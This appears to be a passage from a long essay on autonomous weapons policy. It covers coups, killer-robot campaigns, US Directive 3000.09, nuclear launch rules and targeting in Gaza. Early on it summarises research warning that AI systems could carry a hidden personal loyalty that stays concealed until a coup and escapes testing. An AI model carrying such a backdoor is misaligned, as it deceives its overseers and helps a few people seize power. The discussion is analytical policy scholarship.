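Jason Jordan, in *The Deepest Check to Despotism* (2014), gives this role to the conscience of a nation's soldiers and notes that despots have long tried to get around it by recruiting outsiders, such as the French kings' Swiss guards near Paris and the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard. But even foreign guards want payment. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) points out that an autonomous weapon will not withdraw its support for a policy or demand more pay. It concedes that rule by terror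 rarely lasts but suggests a regime with enough money and technology might survive that way.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who builds or alters the systems could also give them a loyalty that would stay hidden until the coup. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a seizure of power or design new weapons.

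Better machines make this danger worse by reducing the number of people who must obey. Suppose the president needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying, and a single refusal would ruin the plan. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If machines can replace eight of the commanders' units, the president needs only two commanders, and the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch each other, so refusal and obedience both spread, but needing fewer people still helps the president.

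Unreliable machines would not replace eight units, because they would need soldiers to guide, guard and repair them. Every improvement to the machines reduces the number of people who have to cooperate. Better target recognition would answer the objection that machines kill the wrong people, but it would also help a ruler find one opposition leader in a crowd.

This argument applies more strongly to some weapons than to others. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is little use for seizing a capital, but ten thousand armed drones that can patrol streets could help someone do it. The need to persuade many people to take part protects citizens, and putting a human in the loop may not preserve that protection, since one loyal operator could approve hundreds of attacks.

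One reply is that soldiers are a poor safeguard because they often obey unlawful orders. When General Xu Qinxian refused in 1989 to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, the authorities replaced him and his army went in. Soldiers also carry out coups, which a machine built to follow the constitution would not join. These are good reasons not to romanticise armies, but the possibility of refusal can restrain a ruler even if most soldiers would obey, because a ruler who cannot tell who will refuse may never give the order.

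The other reply is that engineers could build machines to refuse illegal orders. Arkin's governor already blocks attacks that break its rules, and a designer could add a rule against firing on peaceful protesters. Testers could give the machine thousands of illegal orders to check that it refuses, which they cannot do with a general. But whoever controls the software could remove the rule from every machine at once, whereas a ruler has to win over human commanders separately. Tests could also miss a secret loyalty that only one person's command triggers.

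Even a machine that reliably refused unlawful orders might obey a president who first changed the law, or who declared an emergency that a frightened court upheld. A soldier can refuse even a lawful order, at the risk of prison. If designers gave machines that freedom, the machines would judge for themselves which government deserved obedience, and few supporters of human control want that.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups. They also propose that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of them to seize power. With such rules, a coup could again require many people's cooperation. If a coup with machines required as many willing people as a coup with soldiers, this argument for keeping soldiers would no longer apply. It would apply again if a later government put the machines back under one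 person's command.

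## The campaign against killer robots and its claim that machines cannot recognise civilians

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots led with the claim that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. This was a simpler argument than the worry that a ruler could turn machines on a crowd that soldiers would refuse to attack, which has never been the main public argument against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign, and Stephen Goose, who ran its arms division, gives that worry two sentences in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014).

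Seven organisations founded the campaign in New York in October 2012. A month later, Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, and opened its press release by asking governments to ban the weapons because of the danger to civilians. The report called distinction between civilians and combatants arguably the "bedrock principle" of the laws of war and concluded that the weapons appeared unable to follow it. In 2014, Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* acknowledged that the organisation's earlier papers had focused on civilians in war, and extended the case against the weapons to policing.

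The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013 with several reasons for a ban. *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), its statement, first lists the concern that robots lack the judgement needed to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to assess proportionality. It then raises accountability, arms races and the risk that governments would go to war more readily if their own soldiers were safe. In the same statement, the Nobel laureate Jody Williams said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions crossed a moral line.

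### What the landmine ban taught campaigners

Many of the campaigners had already won bans on other weapons. Williams received the Nobel Peace Prize for work against landmines, and Goose chaired the coalitions against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many smaller ones). According to Fortune in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, they hoped at the launch to build on the strategies behind those bans. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), which is critical of the campaign, describes it as following the landmine model, with *Losing Humanity* as its manifesto.

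Both earlier campaigns had called their weapons indiscriminate. Under the laws of war, a weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a particular military target or confine its effects to one. The law already forbids such weapons, so campaigners who show that a weapon is indiscriminate need not persuade governments to accept a new moral principle.

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how campaigners won a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Governments had long considered these mines legal, defensive and useful. Campaigners collected casualty figures from field hospitals, photographed people who had lost limbs, and added up what it cost to clear farmland and care for survivors. They also cited studies that found mines had little effect on the outcomes of wars. A treaty banned the mines in 1997. Campaigners then argued that unexploded bomblets from cluster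 munitions were effectively landmines, and a treaty banned cluster munitions in 2008.

Governments first tried to solve the landmine problem with better technology. A United Nations review conference in the mid-1990s distinguished "dumb" mines from "smart" ones, which destroy or disable themselves after a set time. Campaigners and sympathetic governments considered this too weak and negotiated a complete ban elsewhere. Their argument still applied to smart mines, which cannot tell who is stepping on them any better than dumb ones can. Better target recognition in a drone, by contrast, would fix the fault that the campaign against killer robots complained of.

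Campaigners also had few of the other things that had made the case against landmines persuasive. In 2013 there were no victims to photograph. Autonomous weapons cause no typical injury, and an inspector cannot always tell whether a weapon is autonomous by looking at it.

The campaign often cited the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had made serious use of such weapons. That ban protects soldiers and rests on the rule against suffering that serves no military purpose. A more accurate laser would only blind people more reliably, so technical progress could not have weakened the case for the ban. But campaigners could not reuse this reasoning, because death by an autonomous drone need not involve more suffering than death by any other drone.

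### Rosert and Sauer's critique

In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, argue that campaigners should stop leading with the claim that machines cannot reliably recognise civilians. Both agree that the claim is true of present machines, and both want a ban. Sauer belongs to one of the groups behind the campaign.

Rosert and Sauer worry mainly that the claim has a possible "expiration date". If a weapon is unlawful because it cannot tell civilians from combatants, it becomes lawful once it can. They consider a weapon that can do this unlikely but not impossible, and they complain that opponents of a ban keep drawing campaigners into pointless arguments about hypothetical software.

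Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, had raised the problem within months of *Losing Humanity*. In *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), he argues that weapons unable to meet the legal standards are already illegal, with or without a new treaty. He adds that some autonomous weapons might meet the standards, and that a total ban would give up weapons that could spare civilians. Goose's article answers the first point well. The laws of war govern only how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also stop states from developing and producing them, and lawyers would not have to judge each attack separately. The article doesn't answer the second point, because being easier to enforce doesn't justify extending a ban to weapons that meet the legal standards.

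Rosert and Sauer also object that if the trouble with autonomous weapons is that they kill civilians, there seems to be nothing wrong with using them to kill the three soldiers loading rockets. Campaigners can reply that warning of one danger does not mean approving of everything else. But people who draft a treaty to protect civilians have no reason to include a clause that protects soldiers, so the campaign's focus on civilians could leave soldiers unprotected.

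Finally, the claim leaves room for exceptions where there are no civilians. Governments could accept all of *Losing Humanity* and still allow the weapons on the high seas, or in a "kill box", an area in which commanders have cleared their forces to attack. Goose opposes such exceptions because he thinks armies that owned the weapons would be tempted to use them elsewhere in the heat of battle. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how armies behave, so it needs evidence of how well they have kept to similar limits in the past, rather than evidence about machine vision.

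### Whether to put dignity first

Rosert and Sauer propose that campaigners lead with human dignity, specifically the claim that only people should ever decide to kill. This argument would protect soldiers as well as civilians, allow no exception for the high seas and remain true however accurate the machines became. They also expect it to work well in a campaign, since most people's dislike of the weapons is a gut reaction that has little to do with the law. They add that when no soldier carries the burden of having killed, a society may lose touch with its own humanitarian norms.

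The proposal has legal drawbacks. The duty to spare civilians binds every state, and lawyers broadly agree on what it forbids. Dignity appears in the United Nations Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German constitution, but none of these specifies which weapons a commander must not use. Rosert and Sauer concede in their 2020 article that meaningful human control is not yet a binding principle of the laws of war, and that the customary law behind it is weaker than the established rules. A campaigner who relies on dignity therefore has to ask governments for a new rule instead of asking them to apply distinction, which they already accept.

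Dignity also carries little weight in the forum where governments have held most of the talks, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention deals with the laws of war, and when its expert group listed ten possible guiding principles in 2018, five were legal and none mentioned dignity. Rosert and Sauer replied in 2019 that dignity matters more in other bodies, such as the General Assembly, and that the talks would probably move elsewhere anyway. But a year later they advised campaigners to keep the talks inside the convention and press for majority voting there. That advice may be sound, but following it would keep the campaign in the forum where dignity, its new leading argument, carries the least weight.

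Human Rights Watch has tried to bring the moral objection into the laws of war through the Martens Clause. Where no specific treaty applies, the clause protects civilians and combatants under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate both. If so, the objection would have a legal basis that does not depend on error rates. Rosert and Sauer welcome the attempt but fear it will start another legal dispute, since lawyers disagree about what the clause requires.

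Another way around the problem is to require human control over all weapons instead of defining which ones are forbidden. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, favours this partly because almost any weapon could be made autonomous. Like Heyns's moratorium, a duty of human control can attract governments with either kind of objection. But governments that worry only about mistakes may want to relax the duty once mistakes become rare.

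The campaign has shifted somewhat towards arguments about dignity. According to Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* (2022), the campaign's primary objection is now ethical, although the most common argument for a ban is still that the weapons cannot obey the laws of war.

### How a policy can fail in a single year

Suppose a country bans autonomous weapons only because they would wrongly kill civilians more often than its soldiers do. In this invented example, soldiers wrongly kill a constant 20 civilians per 1,000 attacks. Machines would wrongly kill 240 per 1,000 attacks in the first year, but engineers halve that rate every year.

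| Year (invented numbers) | Wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks by machines | Wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks by soldiers | Effect of replacing soldiers with machines | Does the argument support the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 20 | 220 more deaths | Yes |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 100 more deaths | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 40 more deaths | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 more deaths | Yes |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 5 fewer deaths | No |

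The machines' error rate declines gradually, but the ban loses its whole justification at once, when that rate falls below the human rate. The largest improvement in the table, a fall of 120 in the machines' toll between the first and second years, leaves the ban justified. The rates cross between the fourth and fifth years, when the toll falls by only 15, the smallest improvement. If commanders also have a duty to use whichever weapon wrongly kills fewer people, the same reasoning means they must not use the machines in the fourth year but must use them in the fifth.

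Supporters of the ban may get little warning before their argument fails. In the fourth year they can still truthfully say that machines kill 50% more civilians than soldiers do, but by the fifth year machines no longer kill more. A treaty signed in the third year would still bind its members then, but they would have lost their reason for staying in it.

The crossing is also hard to postpone for long. After *n* years of halving, the machines' rate is 240 × (1/2)^*n*, which falls below 20 when 2^*n* is greater than 12, after about 3.6 years. The crossing would come just one year later if the machines had started out twice as bad, or if training halved the soldiers' errors. Even a law that required machines to be ten times safer than soldiers would delay the change by only 3.3 years.

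Real error rates may not fall so steadily. Progress could stall at 25 deaths per 1,000 attacks, and the argument would then hold indefinitely. An enemy could also learn to fool the machines and raise their error rate above the soldiers' again, so that the argument for the ban became valid again after the government had repealed the ban.

### What makes the failure worse

The campaign never said how accurate a machine would have to be. That would have been hard to say, because researchers had not systematically compared machines with soldiers, as Trabucco and Heller point out. They suggest starting the comparison with particular tasks, such as recognising that a parked truck is carrying building supplies, or that women cutting grass are holding sickles, not rifles. Soldiers also misidentify people and objects. By Trabucco and Heller's account, human misidentification caused nearly half of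 the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and friendly fire hit 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding one.

The argument depends on the soldiers' error rate as much as on the machines'. If soldiers in the example wrongly killed 40 civilians per 1,000 attacks instead of 20, the machines' error rate would fall below theirs a year earlier. Without an agreed threshold, each side can choose one after seeing the results. An army might announce that its drones now make fewer errors than the average soldier, while critics reply that the drones should have to outperform the best soldiers.

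Even an agreed threshold would be hard to check. In the fifth year, the machines kill 15 civilians per 1,000 attacks and the soldiers kill 20. In a trial of 1,000 attacks each, that difference could easily be due to chance. If each death comes from a separate attack and the errors are independent, testers would need about 11,000 attacks from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

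The army that wants the weapon will usually run those tests, since governments review the legality of their own weapons. It chooses the test range, decides what counts as an error and may keep the results secret. If its range produces only half as many errors as a real battlefield, a machine that would kill 30 civilians per 1,000 attacks in war would appear to kill 15. The army could then announce in the fourth year that its machines were safer than soldiers when they were still more dangerous.

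Machines will also outperform soldiers earlier in easy settings. The table might describe attacks on a country road. At sea, the machines' rate might start at 30 and fall below the soldiers' in the second year. In a town, it might start at 480 and stay above the soldiers' until the sixth. A ban that depends on accuracy would then lose its justification at sea four years before it did in towns. By the time governments argued about towns, navies would have officers trained to use the weapons, and companies would have a product to sell. In Communications of the ACM in 2015, Goose predicted that armies would mass-produce the weapons and spread them around the world once any use became legitimate.

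A ban also becomes fragile if its supporters have only one reason for it. The campaign gave several reasons from the start, but that does not help much if only the danger to civilians persuaded most governments. If campaigners began to stress dignity only after losing the argument about accuracy, it would sound like an excuse. Even someone who thinks the danger to civilians is more urgent therefore has a good reason to make the moral case early.

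Campaigners can also lose credibility by predicting too much. *Losing Humanity* held that the weapons would inherently lack the human qualities that protect civilians. If drones on an open road later spared more civilians than soldiers did, people might ignore the same campaigners' warnings about towns or shared software faults, even though those warnings could still be right. The argument over forecasts continued in 2025, when Heller had to answer the charge that he was too optimistic about technology. His critics, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubted that machines could fit laws designed around human abilities and limitations.

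Goose argues more cautiously than *Losing Humanity*. He grants that nobody can prove whether engineers will ever solve the problem, and appeals instead to the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might cause harm. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. But a ban justified in this way still expires if an army meets that burden, so someone has to say what would count as proof. A ban might also cause harm, as Schmitt's objection suggests, if the forbidden weapons would have spared civilians.

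### When losing the argument is the right result

The country in the example had good reason to adopt its ban. If its forces carry out 1,000 attacks a year, the ban prevents 370 wrongful deaths over the first four years. Keeping it would lead to 5 more deaths in the fifth year and 12 or 13 more in the sixth. Someone who cared only about how many civilians die should therefore want the ban lifted once it no longer saves lives. Trabucco and Heller argue that a government which kept the ban after that point would be preferring "more death to less death" just so that humans did the killing.

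This reply assumes that accuracy was the only concern. Even if it was, a cautious government might wait for a wider margin than 5 deaths in 1,000 attacks, because the tests are uncertain and the weapons could share faults. It could write into the law from the start what error rate would end the ban in each setting, who would measure it, and what would bring the ban back. Everyone would then expect the ban to end in stages, first at sea and last in towns.

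For people with other concerns, the loss of the argument is a real failure. Two members of parliament might both vote for the ban in the first year and both give speeches about civilians. The first is sincere, while the second believes that no machine should choose to kill anyone, even soldiers loading rockets, but thinks a speech about farmers will win more votes. In the fifth year, the first can vote for repeal with a clear conscience. The second still wants the ban, but must now defend it with an argument parliament has never heard, against colleagues who can quote the old speeches.

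## Two American rules, on autonomous weapons and on nuclear launch

The invented country in the last section banned autonomous weapons because they killed more civilians than human soldiers did. The United States has no such ban. Since 2012 it has let its armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons, provided the weapons pass tests and, in most cases, senior officials approve them. It has committed more firmly to keeping a human in control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

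### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* the same month. The policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2012), required designers to make sure that the people using a weapon could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), kept that phrase.

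The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify the phrase.

A person can exercise "appropriate" judgement without approving each attack or constantly controlling the weapon. The commander who released the drone over the road chose the road, the hour and the kind of vehicle to attack. If officials decided that these choices involved enough judgement, using the drone would comply with the rule, even though nobody looked at the three soldiers before it killed them.

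Other requirements are more definite. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attacks within the area and period its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions from an operator. Anyone who uses the weapon must follow the laws of war.

### Who approves a weapon

Three officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. If its software or intended targets later change substantially, it needs both approvals again. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an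 urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

Supervised guns that protect ships or bases from incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, but only if they fire at objects. A sentry gun that selected people as targets would need full approval even with a supervisor beside it. The policy does not cover mines, cyber weapons, or other agencies' weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not bind the CIA.

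Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The drone over the road is autonomous by this definition, because its commander selected only a type of vehicle.

Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the group. If they may, a weapon that never had a senior review would choose targets in much the same way as one that requires such a review.

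### Testing without a pass mark

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for unexpected behaviour, confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and check after software changes that its safety features still work. The military must also monitor the weapon once it is in use. These rules address several problems that make a single accuracy figure misleading, including enemy deception and updates that introduce a shared fault.

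The directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum standards for reliability, but two officials could still disagree about whether the same test results were acceptable.

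Outsiders cannot easily find out what the officials have accepted. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name weapons that had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security infers that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

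The directive therefore mainly requires that a weapon perform as intended, though it also requires approval from named officials. A drone that reliably attacked only what its commander intended under realistic conditions would satisfy most of it. The approvals and legal reviews make particular people answerable for a type of weapon, but not for a particular death. The farmer's widow might not even be able to learn whether anyone had reviewed the drone that killed him.

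The directive allows autonomous weapons one at a time, as each passes its tests. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they now knew which steps to follow. A rule that admits weapons individually cannot lose its justification overnight, as the invented ban did. It resembles the staged law suggested in the last section, except that the military chooses the threshold, runs the tests and can keep the results secret.

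### The pressure to rewrite it in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", which explicitly ties the rule to what machines can do. The review could lead officials to tighten the rule after a bad failure, but the memorandum's stated aim is to speed up the military's use of AI.

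Some of the objections to the rewrite were also about performance. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about friendly fire and fielding weapons too quickly. He asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he also asked how the new version would protect against the risks of software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as part of a weapon, since it may select the target before any drone takes off.

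The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the public rule. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been building an organisation to use the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

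Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to allow people to intervene, and to record the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. An investigator into the farmer's death could then examine these records. The draft also requires that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

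However, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It gave the job of checking the weapons to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

None of this was law by early December. By mid-October, the bill had passed the full House but only the committee in the Senate, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. If the Senate's provisions become law, a defence secretary could no longer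 remove the review process by issuing a new directive.

### The promises about nuclear launch

The Senate draft would forbid the military to use AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban AI altogether from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, no matter how well the AI performed in tests.

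The government had already made similar promises, which varied widely in legal force. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a public statement of nuclear policy, committed the government to keeping a human "in the loop". In October 2024 the administration issued a memorandum on AI, NSM-25, with accompanying guidance that forbade agencies to use AI to remove that human. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control when they met in Lima the next month, and in December Congress added a statement of policy to the defence act for fiscal 2025.

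| Commitment | What it covers | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy of a former administration, which a successor can replace without Congress |
| Guidance issued with NSM-25, 2024 | The same actions | Apparently withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A political statement that never bound either country |
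| Defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty attached |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not yet law |

The guidance probably lapsed as a side effect. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that Trump's order rescinded NSM-25, and the order also covers "associated guidance". The order's published text does not mention nuclear weapons, so it does not show that Trump wants machines to launch them. But the order removed what seems to have been an explicit prohibition without publicly replacing it.

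The 2022 review covers the people who inform the president as well as the president's own decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. A government could keep the promise in that statement and still let software interpret the satellite data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a president approved the recommendation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left it out.

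### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

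Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as genuine. His job was to *inform* the decision, a role that the 2022 wording protects but the statement by Biden and Xi does not.

The alarm also shows why warning systems must be extraordinarily accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack occurs once in 1,000 years, and that a system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm once every ten years. Over 1,000 years, it would give 100 false alarms and one true one. A machine that launched at every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time. If engineers reduced false alarms to one a century, the machine would still be wrong about 91% of the time.

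To doubt the satellite warning, Petrov needed to know how unlikely an attack was and how strange an attack with only five missiles would be. Engineers could build that knowledge into a machine, along with a check against ground radar, and the machine might then have reached the same conclusion. Petrov later recalled that he had been far from sure, and another officer might have passed on the warning. People also cause false alarms. In November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet attack because a simulated one had got into the live warning system.

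The lesson usually drawn from 1983, that a person must check the machine, is therefore capability-based. It would no longer apply if machines became better than duty officers at recognising false alarms, though this would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that false alarms came less often than once in 1,000 years, testers would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without one. They could simulate attacks instead, but the simulation would have to include causes of false alarms that nobody had thought of. In 1983 the cause was sunlight on clouds, which few people had been worried about.

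### A warning system that is never wrong

Suppose engineers built a warning system that detected every missile and never raised a false alarm. Nobody would then need an officer like Petrov to doubt the alarm. But the system would establish only that missiles were coming, and they might have been launched by a rogue commander or a technical accident. Automatic retaliation would then turn one side's mistake into a nuclear war, whereas a president could call the other government or wait to see what the missiles hit.

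Even if a better machine could also read the enemy's intentions correctly, someone would have to decide how to respond to a deliberate attack. Retaliation could kill tens of millions of people who had no say in their government's decision, and might save nobody on the president's own side. A president might retaliate fully, attack only military bases, or refuse. Testers cannot score a machine on this choice, because people would disagree about the right answer even if they agreed on the facts.

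The legitimacy-based argument would apply even if a machine could choose wisely. If only people who answer to citizens may order killing in their name, a machine has no authority to make a decision that could destroy nations.

Authority is a better basis for the nuclear rule than dignity or punishment. A warhead kills everyone in a city without regard for them as individuals, whoever ordered the launch, and there might be no court left to try that person. Authority matters more here than it does for the drone over the road, because the commander who released the drone was carrying out a war that others had authorised, whereas a nuclear launch could start a different war or destroy the country that fought it.

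One weakness of the American system is that the president can order a launch without the agreement of Congress or the cabinet, and might have less than ten minutes to decide during an attack. This arrangement meets the literal terms of the promises to keep a human in the loop. But the argument from authority also supports involving more people when there is time, particularly if the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

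Citizens could also authorise a machine in advance. They might do so if they feared that an enemy would kill their leaders in a first strike, since an enemy who expected automatic retaliation would have less reason to try. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Soviet planners reportedly considered removing the officers but kept them. If a democracy passed a law authorising a similar system without the officers, it would be harder to say that the machine had no authority, although the people in the target country would have authorised neither the machine nor the president.

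The nuclear rule would therefore still be justified if warning systems were perfect, but its supporters could no longer rely on the 1983 false alarm. It is also much less of a burden than a similar rule for drones would be. A president's decision takes minutes and may never be needed, whereas requiring a person to approve every drone attack would slow an army down every day and, in some cases, lead to more civilian deaths. Officials may accept the nuclear rule only because it hinders them so little, so their support does not show that they would keep a human in other lethal decisions once machines could make those decisions better.

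## Targeting by machine in Gaza and Ukraine

Requiring a human to approve each strike puts little burden on an army if the approval takes only seconds. Israeli intelligence officers say their army often took only seconds to approve an air strike in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In Ukraine, where radio jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, both sides have reportedly tested drones that choose a target without human approval.

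### The Lavender list

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described a program called Lavender that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the most junior, as possible bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

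Lavender reportedly scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely he was to be a militant. According to Fortune (2024), its training data included civil defence workers, so it may have learned to classify people like them as militants. Ynetnews reports that the army approved Lavender's extensive use after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and found 90% correct. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

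The sample showed only whether Lavender had picked the right people, not how many others would die with them. The officers said the army used another program, called "Where's Daddy?", to learn when the marked men had arrived home, and usually bombed them there at night with their families present, so even an error-free list would not have protected the families.

A person approved each strike. One officer told Abraham that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. At that pace, a single officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. Nobody had to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why Lavender had flagged someone. The check could catch a woman on the list but not a male civilian. If 10 of every 100 people on the list were there by mistake, and 9 of those 10 were men, the check would remove only one of the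 10.

The Israeli military disputes this account in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It also says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

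The two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. Their descriptions of the approvals could both be accurate, because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what people did when superiors kept demanding more targets. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to them, but judges that the evidence suggests an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

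The Israeli military confirms that it uses software to compile information on suspected militants, but the figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds come from the officers.

### Automation bias

One soldier gave a reason other than haste for relying on the software: "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," he said in an interview quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, adding that the machine "did it coldly". Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely on a machine's answer more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good, is called algorithm aversion.

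Automation bias can kill people even when the machine only advises. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. The automated system had misidentified the planes, and the crews routinely accepted its settings.

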